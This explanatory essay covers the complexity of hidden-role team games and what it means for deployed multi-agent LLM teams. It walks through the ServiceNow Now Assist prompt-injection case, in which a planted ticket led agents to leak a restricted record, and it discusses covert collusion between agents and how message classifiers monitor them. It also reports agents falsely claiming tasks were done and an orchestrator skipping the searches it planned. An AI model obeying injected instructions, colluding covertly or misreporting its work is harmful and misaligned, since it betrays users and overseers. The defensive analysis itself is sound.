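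The reduced five-player game with no special roles has only about 5,900 endings. The largest game Carminati and colleagues solved has 26 million endings according to the paper's text, but about 180 million according to one of its tables. On a machine with 64 processors, an improved form of counterfactual regret minimization solved it to within 0.001 in less than ten minutes. Finding the exact fractions took between a few hours and a few tens of hours.

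The five-player game with two Mordreds is the only newly solved version whose best plan the paper explains in full. Merlin tells the mediator "I am Merlin", and the traitors do best not to make the same claim. If Merlin is labelled A and the others, in random order, B, C, D and E, the mediator sends ABC, then ABD, then ABE, stopping when a mission succeeds. Only one of the six trios containing A is entirely loyal, so the mediator's three include it half the time.

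B goes on every mission to hide Merlin. If ABC succeeds, the traitors have to guess among three players, and if a later mission succeeds, they still can't tell A from B. The loyal side therefore wins with probability

1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18.

The best plans for the other new cases randomize over many more choices. Carminati and colleagues expect most optimal strategies to be "inscrutable to humans", judging by the awkward fractions in the table. They also think the best communication in hidden-role games will often look more like a cryptographic procedure than ordinary conversation.

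## What happens when one of those conditions is missing?

The fast algorithm needs private messages, a coordinated adversary and a loyal majority. Carminati and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to compute the team's guaranteed value when these conditions fail. Their results, for teams with a fixed number of members, are as follows:

| Adversary | No messages | Public messages only | Private messages as well |
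|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated, always a minority | NP-complete | NP-hard | in P (fast) |
| Coordinated, may be half the team or more | NP-complete | NP-hard | open problem |
| Uncoordinated, always a minority | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |
| Uncoordinated, may be half the team or more | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

The "hard" entries mean only that a problem is at least that difficult. With public messages, it isn't even clear that a computer could find the value in finite time. A team might always do slightly better with a longer conversation, and nobody knows how to tell when talking longer will stop helping. The revelation principle solves this problem for a team with private channels and a loyal majority, because one honest report and one recommendation per step are enough. Carminati and colleagues ask whether a similar principle exists for public messages. They consider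 the question particularly important because people who play these games often have to talk in front of everyone.

### When everyone can read every message

The proof that the problem remains NP-hard with public messages uses a game played on a network of points joined by lines. A triangle is enough to show how the proof works.

Two loyal players, A and B, face a known opponent, C. Nature draws one of the triangle's corners, X, Y or Z, for A and then separately draws one for B. Each sees only its own corner. A and B can talk for as long as they like, but C hears everything. Then A and B each choose a bit, and at the same moment C guesses which corner A saw and which corner B saw. The team's payoff is the sum of these amounts:

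- If A and B saw different corners joined by an edge and chose different bits, the team wins 1.
- If they saw the same corner and chose different bits, the team loses 10.
- If C guesses both corners correctly, the team loses 80. Otherwise it wins 10.

There are nine equally likely draws. A and B see the same corner in three of them. The other six include each edge twice, because "A sees X and B sees Y" and "A sees Y and B sees X" are different draws.

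Suppose first that A and B say nothing. C's guess is then right one time in nine, and the third item averages (−80 + 8 × 10)/9 = 0. A and B want to choose the same bit when they have seen the same corner, and different bits as often as possible otherwise. If A always chose 0 and B always chose 1, they would win 1 on six of the nine draws and lose 10 on the other three, for an average of −8/3. They do better if they agree on one bit for each corner.

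A rule of this kind divides the corners into two groups, and the team wins 1 whenever the two corners drawn are joined by an edge and are in different groups. Such a division is called a cut, and a maximum cut separates as many edges as possible. With three corners and two possible bit values, two corners must share a bit, so a cut can separate at most two of the triangle's three edges. If X and Y get 0 and Z gets 1, the team wins on four of the nine possible draws (XZ, ZX, YZ and ZY), and its average payoff is 4/9.

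For a network with *n* points whose maximum cut separates *c* edges, the same calculation gives 2*c*/*n*². (The proof in *Hidden-Role Games* scales up the payoffs to remove the *n*² and gives the value as *c*, although under its rules each edge comes up twice. The factor of two makes no difference to the argument.)

A and B would do worse if A announced its corner. B could then choose the opposite bit whenever its own corner was different, so they would win on all six draws with different corners and raise that part of their payoff from 4/9 to 6/9. But C would also know A's corner and would guess B's correctly a third of the time. The third item would average (−80 + 2 × 10)/3 = −20, a loss far larger than the gain.

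A vaguer hint also lowers the team's average payoff. Suppose that after some conversation the likeliest pair of corners has probability 1/9 + *δ* instead of 1/9. C guesses that pair, which lowers the team's payoff by 90*δ* on average. None of the other eight pairs can have lost more than 8*δ* of probability, so the hint can gain A and B at most 72*δ*. The loss therefore exceeds the gain for every hint, however small. Messages that reveal nothing about the corners, such as the result of a public coin toss, can only help A and B choose among rules they could have agreed on beforehand.

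The argument works for any network if the penalties are large enough, and they need to grow only as a fixed power of *n*. Finding the size of a maximum cut is NP-hard in general, so finding what A and B can guarantee is NP-hard too, even to within a small error.

A and B know who the only adversary in this game is, so the hardness comes from the leak, not from uncertainty about who the adversary is. If A could tell B its corner in private, they would win on every edge of any network without needing to find a maximum cut. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe the same pattern for teams with known sides. They rate the problem "very hard" for a team that can never communicate, "sometimes hard" for one that can coordinate only before play, and polynomial for one that can talk privately during play.

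### Compromised members who can't pool what they know

Private channels and a loyal majority no longer guarantee a fast algorithm when the compromised members are separate players. Working out how much damage those members can do becomes a team problem itself.

Suppose chance picks two of five players to be compromised. These two play the clause game from Koller and Megiddo's proof, in which one sees a clause of a 3SAT formula and names a variable, and the other sets it to true or false without seeing the clause. The team loses 1 if this makes the clause true and nothing otherwise. The loyal members decide only how much communication to allow. They should allow none, since a single private message could tell the second player which clause its partner saw.

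The compromised pair's best plan makes the clause true as often as the best truth assignment does. With the earlier formula of eight clauses, the pair succeeds 7/8 of the time. To know how much it will lose, the team has to find the largest fraction of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. The team is guaranteed to avoid a loss some of the time only if no assignment satisfies the whole formula. Checking that none does is a coNP problem, because a single satisfying assignment is enough to disprove it.

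The loyal members already know what to do in this game. They just can't easily compute how much harm to expect. In a game where they had to choose between several plans, they might need such a calculation for each one. (The compromised members face the same hard search and might never find their best attack, but the guaranteed value assumes that they do.)

A cautious team can avoid this problem by assuming that the adversary is coordinated. Compromised members who pool their information can do at least as much damage as those who don't, so a plan computed for a coordinated adversary guarantees the team at least the computed value if the members act separately. With a loyal majority and private channels, the fast algorithm is enough to compute this plan.

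But the estimate may be very pessimistic. In the clause game, a coordinated adversary would always win, so the estimated loss is 1 instead of 7/8. In another game, one compromised member sees a number from 1 to 100, a second compromised member has to name it, and the team scores 1 if the second member fails. If the loyal members forbid all messages, the second member can only guess, so the team scores 99/100 on average. Treating the two compromised members as one coordinated adversary gives an estimated score of 0.

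The rules of the clause game give the two compromised members different information. Carminati and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-hard even if the compromised members start out knowing only who is on which side. Their version has a mediator and four other players, two of them compromised. Nature assigns each of the four a point on a network and tells only the mediator. Each loyal player must later name its own point or the team takes a heavy penalty, so the mediator has to tell the loyal players their points. It doesn't know who is loyal, so it has to tell the compromised players theirs too.

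The compromised pair then play the cut game for their own benefit. Each chooses a bit, and the team loses 1 if the pair's points are joined by a line and their bits differ. If they have the same point but choose different bits, the team wins a large amount. They would like to tell each other their points, but everyone can see who writes to whom, and the loyal players write only to the mediator. A compromised player who wrote to its partner would reveal itself, and the team wins another large amount for naming a compromised player. The two therefore don't write to each other, and they do best by following a maximum cut. The mediator's messages made their problem hard by giving them different information.

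None of this can happen with a single compromised member, because it has no partner whose observations it might lack. Once the team has fixed its plan, a lone adversary with perfect recall can find its most damaging reply by working backward from the endings of the game tree, and anyone else can do the same calculation to see what the plan guarantees. This is why the problem without messages is only NP-complete against one opponent but Σ₂ᴾ-complete against several with different information. Carminati and colleagues found the same contrast for teams with known sides.

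A second adversary makes it harder to find even one Nash equilibrium, good or bad, when teammates choose independently. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that with two players on each side, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as in games where the players' interests can differ in any way. For a team that faces a single opponent, the problem belongs to a class that lies within the class for two opponents and may be smaller.

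### Public messages and several adversaries

When the team can send only public messages and the compromised members can't pool their information, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The proof uses nine players, four of them compromised. Three loyal players and three compromised ones each receive a variable from a formula and choose its value, as in the proof for two teams with known sides.

The players could now get around the problem by talking, so Carminati and colleagues add a guesser to each side. The compromised guesser wins a large reward for working out what the three loyal players saw, which discourages those players from discussing their variables in public. The loyal guesser wins a reward for naming one of the three compromised players. If the loyal players are silent, anyone who speaks is compromised, so the compromised players have to keep quiet as well. The ninth player is there only to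 give the loyal side a majority.

### When the adversary may control half the team

The open problem in the table is the case where the team has private channels and a coordinated adversary may control half the members or more. Carminati and colleagues have neither a fast algorithm for this case nor a proof that it is hard. Their method fails here because the loyal members can no longer be sure that messages among themselves can replace a mediator.

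The team can still compute an upper limit on what it can guarantee on its own, which is the value it could guarantee with a trusted mediator. This is an upper limit because adding a mediator never makes a team worse off, and it is easy to compute even when most members are compromised. Without the mediator, the team may achieve much less.

If exactly one member is loyal, it has nobody to coordinate with, so it plays a two-player game against everyone else. Linear programming solves that game quickly. When the number of compromised members is fixed and known, the smallest open case is therefore a team of four with two compromised members.

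The majority a team needs also depends on whether its messages arrive on time. Carminati and colleagues assume that every message arrives in the next round. If messages can take any length of time, a member who hears nothing can't tell whether a colleague's message is late or the colleague never sent it. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) studies this problem for players who may be malicious or may collude for their own gain. Earlier work had shown that the players can replace a mediator if these two groups together make up less than a quarter of them. Geffner and Halpern prove that this limit can't be raised, because with a quarter or more the players can't reproduce some equilibria without a mediator. A team with one malicious player and no other colluders would therefore need at least five members to be sure of replacing the mediator,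 whereas three are enough when messages arrive on time and the team has a broadcast channel.

### Encryption in place of private channels

The hardness results for public messages assume that the adversary has unlimited computing power. If everyone's computing power is limited, the members can create private channels by exchanging encryption keys in public.

In one standard method, A and B openly agree on a prime number and a base, say 11 and 2, and keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. A secretly picks the exponent 3 and announces 2³ = 8. B secretly picks the exponent 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and announces the remainder, 5. A raises B's number to A's secret exponent and gets 5³ = 125, which leaves 4. B raises A's number to B's secret exponent and gets 8⁴ = 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither has announced, and can use it as a key to encrypt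 messages.

C has heard 11, 2, 8 and 5. It could find the key by looking for the exponent that turns 2 into 8, which is called a discrete logarithm. C can try every exponent when the numbers are this small, but this would take far too long with a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long. A and B also need to be sure who sent each number. Otherwise, C could send B a number under A's name and share a key with B. Hidden-role games already assume that every message carries its true sender's name.

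In the triangle game, A could then encrypt its corner and send it to B in front of C. A and B would choose different bits whenever their corners differed, and C could only guess blindly. Their payoff would rise from 4/9 to 6/9 without anyone having to find a maximum cut. More generally, Carminati and colleagues point out that members who can set up private channels this way can also replace a mediator, so their fast algorithm applies again if the adversary is a coordinated minority.

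Encryption can make planning easier in other games too. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) consider games that three or more players repeat forever. Earlier work had suggested that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game was intractable. Halpern and colleagues showed how to compute one quickly by assuming that the players have limited computing power, can remember earlier rounds and can use public-key encryption.

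In this equilibrium, the players follow a fixed sequence of moves. If one departs from it, the others use encryption to agree on a secret random number, which they use to coordinate a punishment the offender can't predict. They encode the encrypted messages in their moves, so they need no separate channel. The offender sees every move but can't work out the secret. Unlike members of a team with hidden roles, though, these players can all see who departed from the sequence.

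This way out works only if the adversary cannot break the encryption. Public-key encryption would be impossible if P equalled NP, so it relies on the same unproved assumption that makes the hardness results meaningful. A particular encryption scheme can also be broken even if that assumption is true. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards.

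People around a table can rarely exchange keys in their heads, so Carminati and colleagues suggest that plans designed for public messages and an all-powerful adversary may be more realistic for human players. Key exchanges are useless against such an adversary, which may leave the team with simpler plans.

Encryption also can't replace a loyal majority. Cleve's limit on fair coin tosses applies even if the compromised members have only modest computing power. And if the compromised members are separate players, the team still faces a coNP-hard problem even when encryption gives it private channels.

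## Do deployed teams of AI agents meet those conditions?

The agents in most current teams are large language models that can use tools, such as a web browser, and message each other in ordinary text. Developers usually build these teams with a framework, which is software that determines which agents can message which others. Framework documentation describes product features, not game-theoretic conditions, so the table's entries are partly inferences from those features and from surveys of attacks.

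| The fast method assumes | Agent teams in 2026 | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| A small, fixed number of members | Often three to six, though some systems create new agents as they run | The share of compromised members can change during a task |
| Private messages, a broadcast channel and prompt delivery | Some frameworks have private messages, while others show everyone everything | Finding the best plan is NP-hard with public messages only |
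| A loyal majority, or a mediator known to be loyal | Neither is certain | The guarantee is lost |
| One mind controls all the compromised members | Sometimes true | The guarantee holds but may be too low |
| Known rules, payoffs and probabilities for each assignment of sides | Rarely known | There is no definite game to solve |
| A game tree small enough to process | True only of very small tasks | The method can't finish |
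| A mediator that never forgets | Language models can lose earlier details | The problem can become NP-hard |
| Compromised members that know their side and want the team to fail | Often false | The guarantee holds but may be too low |

### Who can read the messages

In a group chat built with Microsoft's Agent Framework, an orchestrator chooses the next speaker and sends each reply to all the other agents. Microsoft presents the shared history as a way for agents to refine each other's work. The history is also a public channel, so a compromised member can read everything the loyal members write. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a chain in which one agent passes a conversation to a specialist. The specialist sees the entire earlier conversation by default, but a developer can filter it.

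Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental team feature that comes closer to providing private channels. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, any teammate can message any other by name, and each message goes to a mailbox file on the user's computer. Their privacy presumably depends on which agents can open those files.

These teams have no broadcast channel. An agent that wants to reach everyone has to send separate messages, and a compromised agent could tell each recipient something different. Without a broadcast channel, the fast method needs fewer than a third of the members to be compromised. Anthropic recommends three to five teammates, which makes four to six agents with the lead, so the team could tolerate only one compromised member. With a broadcast channel, five or six agents could tolerate two. (The team's shared task list might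 serve as one if nobody could alter earlier entries.)

The agents also work at their own pace, so a silent agent may be hostile or just busy. If messages can take any length of time, Geffner and Halpern's limit means that a team with even one malicious member needs at least five members.

Developers have good reasons not to give agents perfectly private channels. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, describes compromised agents that coordinate through harmless-looking messages. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. The procedures that replace a mediator would require agents to exchange long strings of random-looking numbers, which such a classifier couldn't easily distinguish from messages between conspiring agents.

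### The orchestrator as a mediator

*InconLens* (2026) lists teams with a central orchestrator among the most widely used designs. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, follows their progress and decides what to do next. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a version called "agents as tools", in which a manager consults specialists but remains in charge of the answer. Such a manager resembles the mediator in Carminati and colleagues' method. If the orchestrator were certain to be loyal, the team wouldn't need a loyal majority to compute its best plan.

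But orchestrators, unlike a mediator, often don't allow for the possibility that a report is false. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 78 recorded runs, or 53.1 percent of the sample, in which an orchestrator accepted one agent's result without checking it against another's. The category seems to be broader than misplaced trust, since in one of these runs the orchestrator planned four searches and then answered from memory without doing any of them.

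The mediator also has to remember every report. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks often compress their history. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that this compression can drop key constraints from the user's instructions. An orchestrator that loses information this way resembles the forgetful player in Koller and Megiddo's hardness proof.

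A more serious difference is that no report can change the rules the theory's mediator follows. Each report is one item from a finite list and can affect only the mediator's next recommendation. A language-model orchestrator reads reports as text, which can contain instructions. Because it reads every member's reports, instructions planted with any member may reach it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents generally can't see the whole task, so the others may also have trouble noticing this.

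Suppose the orchestrator in the five-player matching game is compromised with probability *r*, in which case all five players are loyal. Otherwise, the orchestrator is loyal and one random player is compromised. If the players follow the orchestrator's recommendations, they win with probability 1/6 when it is loyal and never when it is compromised, for an average of (1 − *r*)/6. If they ignore it and toss private coins, they win with probability 1/16 in either case. Following the orchestrator is therefore better than tossing coins only if *r* is below 5/8.

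Players who can message each other privately don't have to take this risk. They can replace the orchestrator with a joint computation and win with probability 1/6 (less a tiny error), whoever is compromised. Developers could also use an ordinary program as the orchestrator. Microsoft's framework, for example, allows a fixed rule to choose the next speaker. Such a program can have bugs, but it won't follow instructions hidden in a message. To act as a mediator, though, it would need a plan covering every report it might receive, and that plan is very hard to compute.

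### How one compromised member becomes several

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested Now Assist, a set of AI agents sold by the business software company ServiceNow. The agents can find and recruit each other when one can't finish a task alone. Costello created a user account that could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and filed a ticket containing instructions for any agent that opened it. When an administrator asked an agent to process the ticket, the agent followed those instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's.

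The attack used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. The attack worked because the agents had the administrator's privileges, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's orchestrator, which was meant to find the most suitable agent for each request, contributed to the attack without being compromised itself. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicizing them, but ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello said the cause was "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug (The Hacker News, 2025).

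It isn't obvious how many members were compromised. The first agent was in effect compromised once it had read the ticket, while the second did its normal job for a teammate it had no reason to distrust. A plan designed for hidden roles would have had the second agent treat the request as possibly hostile, so we could count only the first agent as compromised and attribute the second's behavior to a bad plan. However, if the second agent obeys every request, the attacker effectively controls both.

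Some attacks copy themselves from agent to agent. Yang and colleagues describe several experiments in which malicious instructions spread through messages or shared memory, and note that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. New agents can also inherit a compromised agent's memory or powers. In systems that create agents as they run, the number of members and the share that is compromised may both change during a task. (In Claude Code's teams, only the lead can add teammates.)

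The theory can model an attack that begins halfway through a task, because a member compromised from the start can act loyally until then. It is harder to apply to an attacker who chooses the next victim after watching the team work, because hidden-role games assign the sides at random before play. In Costello's test, for example, the first agent looked for a teammate with the powers it lacked.

Members can also fail together without infecting each other. By default, teammates in Claude Code use the lead's model and load the same project instructions, so a text that misleads one may mislead them all. Suppose each of five agents has a 10 percent chance of being compromised. The team loses its loyal majority about 0.9 percent of the time if the risks are independent, but 10 percent of the time if all five always fail together. Adding four more such agents lowers the chance to about 0.09 percent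 in the first case but leaves it at 10 percent in the second. Using different models and sources of information may therefore protect a team better than adding more copies of the same agent.

Even two compromised agents can be too many for a small team. Yang and colleagues observe that when three of seven agents are malicious, a classical guarantee for unreliable networks no longer applies, because it requires fewer than a third to be faulty. The fast method could still work in that case if the team had a broadcast channel, since the four loyal agents are a majority. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for agent teams, uses teams of four and includes an attack in which two agents with similar jobs deliberately contradict each other. Two compromised agents in a team of four is the smallest case for which nobody knows whether a team without a mediator can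 compute its best plan quickly.

### What the team would have to know

A team can't compute its best plan without knowing how likely each assignment of sides is. In the coin game, B should trust A's report if A is compromised less than half the time and ignore it otherwise. If B knows only that the probability is between 1/10 and 6/10, the cautious choice is to ignore the report and score 1/2. If the true probability is 1/10, B could have guaranteed 9/10 by trusting the report, so the team loses nearly half its possible payoff because B doesn't know the probability.

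Good estimates are hard to find. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across separate sessions, such as a document that corrupts an agent's memory and affects its work weeks later. Attackers also choose their targets, so the frequency of past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one.

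The team could avoid estimating probabilities by assuming that the adversary chooses whom to compromise, up to a fixed number. The mediator would then face an adversary with one extra move at the start, and the same method should still work. The guarantee in the matching game stays at 1/6 because the members are interchangeable, but it could be much lower in a team where one agent controls the money and another checks spelling.

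The team also needs to know the rules and the payoffs. Even the list of players might have been wrong in Now Assist, which grouped agents into teams by default, often without users realizing it. Many tasks, such as writing a useful report, have no agreed score. When this information is missing, the theory can't be applied because the game isn't fully defined.

### How large the game is

Even a completely specified task can be far too large for the method. If an agent chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible paths, and a computer that processed a billion paths a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them all. With one compromised member, the game between the mediator and the adversary is at most the square of the tree's size, or around 10^40 positions. The method is fast relative to the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the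 length of the task.

Avalon has an enormous game tree, and Carminati and colleagues had to prove that most of its choices don't affect the result before they could solve it. Avalon also has short, fixed rules, whereas an agent that edits a large program or searches the web has far more choices, and nobody has comparable proofs about which ones matter.

Control theorists often describe a long task with a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, instead of a tree. A Dec-POMDP lists the states the world can be in, how likely each combination of actions is to lead from one state to another, what each agent may observe, and what reward the team receives. It can be much shorter than the tree because many paths through the tree lead to the same state.

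But a game with a short description can require a very long plan. If an agent makes one of two observations before each of 20 actions, it can have about 2.1 million observation histories, and its strategy has to specify an action for each one.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman (journal version 2002), shows how hard this makes planning. For two or more cooperating agents, deciding whether some joint plan earns a given reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), even when the task has fewer steps than states. All the agents are loyal, so the problem is this hard even without a traitor.

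The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor so that neighboring tiles match. A floor with 2^20 squares on each side has about a trillion squares, but each coordinate takes only 20 binary digits. Over 80 steps, nature chooses two squares at random, one digit at a time. A sees the coordinates of the first square and B sees those of the second. Each then names a tile.

The team loses 1 if A and B name different tiles for the same square, mismatched tiles for neighboring squares, or the wrong tile when A's square is the top left corner. Otherwise it scores 0. A and B can be sure of scoring 0 only if a valid tiling exists, and their plan must then specify a tile for each of the trillion squares. The game's description stays small because its states record only how the two squares are related, not where they are.

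No algorithm can be both fast and correct on every Dec-POMDP, even if P equals NP. The best possible algorithm probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Sharing information makes planning easier, but the problem can still be hard. If all the agents always see the full state, planning is in P. If they pool incomplete observations, they act as a single planner with perfect recall. That planner's problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Most theorists think this class contains problems much harder than those in NP. A loyal orchestrator that receives every report would therefore remove one source of difficulty, but in the worst case it probably still couldn't efficiently compute the best plan for a compactly described task.

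### What a compromised member wants

In hidden-role games, compromised members know which side they are on, know who else is on it, and want the team to fail. The first agent in Costello's test probably met none of these conditions. It was following instructions it had mistaken for part of its job, including one to return to the original task afterward.

The guarantee still covers such an agent, because it holds for everything a compromised member might do, including mistakes. But the guaranteed score may be much lower than the team could achieve. Suppose A in the coin game is compromised with probability 6/10. The plan with the best guarantee ignores A and scores 1/2. If the attacker only wants A to leak the result to an outsider, A will still report the coin truthfully to B, and trusting A would score 1. If a compromised A produces nonsense, like one type of agent in Kavathekar and colleagues'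 tests, and reports heads or tails at random, trusting A would score 0.7.

A more realistic model would give the compromised member its own goal, but the team would then have to know that goal. A plan that assumes the attacker only wants to steal data could fail badly if the attacker wants to sabotage the work.

Assuming that the adversary knows the team's plan is less pessimistic than it sounds, because even an outsider may be able to learn it. Yang and colleagues cite work on extracting a team's prompts, tools and structure. Treating several compromised agents as one coordinated adversary is also safe, though it may overstate the danger if they can't share what they see.

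Mistakes by loyal members are a bigger problem. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes "rogue" agents that drift from the user's intentions without any attacker, as small errors build up over a long task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, stored files and lasting memories. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

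Carminati and colleagues' mediator treats an impossible report as proof that its sender is compromised, so with agents like these, it would treat loyal members who make honest errors as compromised. A designer could model such errors as chance moves in the game, but would need some idea of how often they happen. If every member sometimes departs from the plan unpredictably, none of them is loyal in the theory's sense, and the guarantee no longer applies.

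The guarantee also covers only the harm that the payoffs measure. If Costello's agents had scored 1 for categorizing the ticket correctly and 0 otherwise, they could have leaked the restricted ticket and still scored 1.

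## Is it easier to find some equilibrium than the best one?

A team that can't compute the plan with the highest guarantee might settle for any Nash equilibrium, in which no member has a reason to change its behavior alone. Finding one is easy in small games, even when the members distrust one another. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version of the stag hunt, in which all players choose Stag or Hare at the same time. If all four choose Stag, each earns 10. Otherwise, anyone who chose Stag earns 0. A player who chooses Hare earns 3 whatever the others do.

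Everyone choosing Stag is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would earn 3 instead of 10. Everyone choosing Hare is another, because a player who switched alone would earn 0 instead of 3. Suppose a loyal member believes with probability *p* that at least one teammate will choose Hare. Stag then earns 10(1 − *p*) on average, so it pays as long as

10(1 − *p*) ≥ 3,

which means that *p* is at most 0.7. A member who sees a 10 percent chance that a compromised teammate will choose Hare, and expects everyone else to choose Stag, should still choose Stag and earn 9 on average.

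Small doubts about several teammates add up, though. If each of the three teammates independently chooses Stag with probability *s*, all three do so with probability *s*³, and Stag is the better choice only if *s* is at least about 0.67. Choosing Stag is less risky if fewer hunters are needed to catch it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* requires all four, but *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies a version with an adjustable threshold. If three hunters were enough, one compromised member couldn't spoil the hunt. Everyone choosing Hare would still be an equilibrium unless one hunter could catch the stag alone.

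Distrust alone therefore doesn't make an equilibrium hard to find. Each player here has two actions and observes nothing before choosing. Finding an equilibrium becomes hard in large games, where members have many options or see different things.

### Improving a plan one member at a time

A loyal team with common payoffs can find an equilibrium by starting from any joint plan without randomness and letting one member at a time improve it. Every change raises the team's payoff, so the team never returns to an earlier plan. A finite game has finitely many such plans, so the process must end at one that no member can improve alone.

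In Chu and Halpern's game with a formula of *n* clauses, each clause contributes either 1/*n* or nothing to the team's expected payoff. Every improvement to the team's plan therefore adds at least 1/*n*, so the plan reaches an equilibrium after at most *n* improvements. For each variable, B has named some plain literals and some negated ones, and A can make at least half of them true by choosing the value that satisfies the more common kind. Every equilibrium therefore earns at least 1/2. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, an arbitrary equilibrium is easier to find in this game.

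The argument fails when payoffs differ enormously in size. Suppose the members have to split into two groups, and the team's score is the total weight of the pairs placed in different groups. If the weights have 50 binary digits, the total can exceed 10^15, and a member who switches groups may raise it by only 1. The process still ends, but it can take exponentially many steps.

### CLS and PPAD

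John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomize. (A game may have no equilibrium if a forgetful player randomizes each decision separately, as in the penalty kick example.) Theorists therefore classify the task of finding an equilibrium rather than the question of whether one exists. They group such tasks by the reason a solution has to exist.

For the class PLS, a solution must exist for the reason we just used: someone who keeps climbing a finite hill eventually reaches a spot with no higher neighbor.

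Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. The problem that defines this class is like finding a dead end in a huge building whose rooms are connected by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and you start in a room with a way out but no way in. You can never return to a room you have visited, because the first room has no way in and you have already used the only way into each of the others. If you keep walking, you must therefore reach a dead end eventually. But the route may pass through exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows a fast general shortcut.

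CLS ("continuous local search") problems resemble climbing a smooth landscape, where a player can adjust a probability slightly instead of jumping from one action to another. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* that these problems have solutions for both of the reasons above. In 2022, Fearnley and others proved that CLS is exactly the overlap between PPAD and PLS, so a PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as a CLS-complete one.

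Fast algorithms for NP would also solve every problem in these classes. The reverse probably isn't true, because if one of these problems were NP-hard, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. These classes probably still contain hard problems, since a fast algorithm even for CLS would contradict widely held assumptions in cryptography.

The difficulty also depends on how much error the team will accept. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) gives a game between two teammates and one adversary whose only equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full. Theorists therefore look for an *ε*-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than *ε* by changing its strategy alone. An algorithm whose running time grows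 with 1/*ε* may be fast enough for an error of 1/100 but too slow for an error of 1/10^50.

### Two teammates against one adversary

The same 2025 paper proves that finding an *ε*-equilibrium is CLS-complete when two teammates face one adversary. The game is given as a table that lists the payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices, but the hardness doesn't depend on any other hidden information.

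Without the adversary, the pair could pick the largest entry in the table. The proof by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues rules this out with an adversary that profits from any difference between the teammates' strategies, which forces them to use the same one. Suppose two players score 1 when one goes left and the other goes right. They can easily agree on who goes where, but if both have to use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin. Ghosh and Hollender showed in 2024 that in larger games with common payoffs, finding an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is CLS-complete.

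This result concerns extremely small errors. If the permitted error shrinks only as a fixed power of the game's size, a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium.

The best guarantee is hard to compute even with that much error. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) with a game about coloring a network of *n* points. Two teammates each name a point and one of three colors. The opponent picks one of the teammates and guesses which point that teammate named. The opponent scores 1 if the guess is right, or if the teammates give the same point different colors or two linked points the same color.

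If three colors are enough to color a network of *n* points so that no two linked points share a color, the teammates can agree on such a coloring and each name a random point with its color. They never contradict each other, and the opponent scores 1/*n* on average. If three colors aren't enough, the opponent can always get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). For ten points, these values are 0.1 and about 0.103. Estimating the pair's guarantee closely enough to distinguish the two cases would solve the three-coloring problem, which is NP-complete.

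### More players on each side

With many players, even writing down the table becomes impractical. Fifty players with two actions each have about 10^15 combinations of actions. A polymatrix game avoids this by giving each pair of players its own small table and adding up the results. Fifty players then need at most 1,225 tables with four combinations each.

Hollender and colleagues study polymatrix games between two teams, where teammates get identical payoffs from the games they play with each other and opponents get opposite payoffs. They prove that finding an *ε*-equilibrium is CLS-hard for exponentially small *ε*, even when every player has only two actions and the members of one team play no games with each other. Under that last restriction, the problem is CLS-complete. They also give a simple algorithm whose running time grows as 1/*ε*², so making *ε* ten times smaller takes about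 a hundred times as long.

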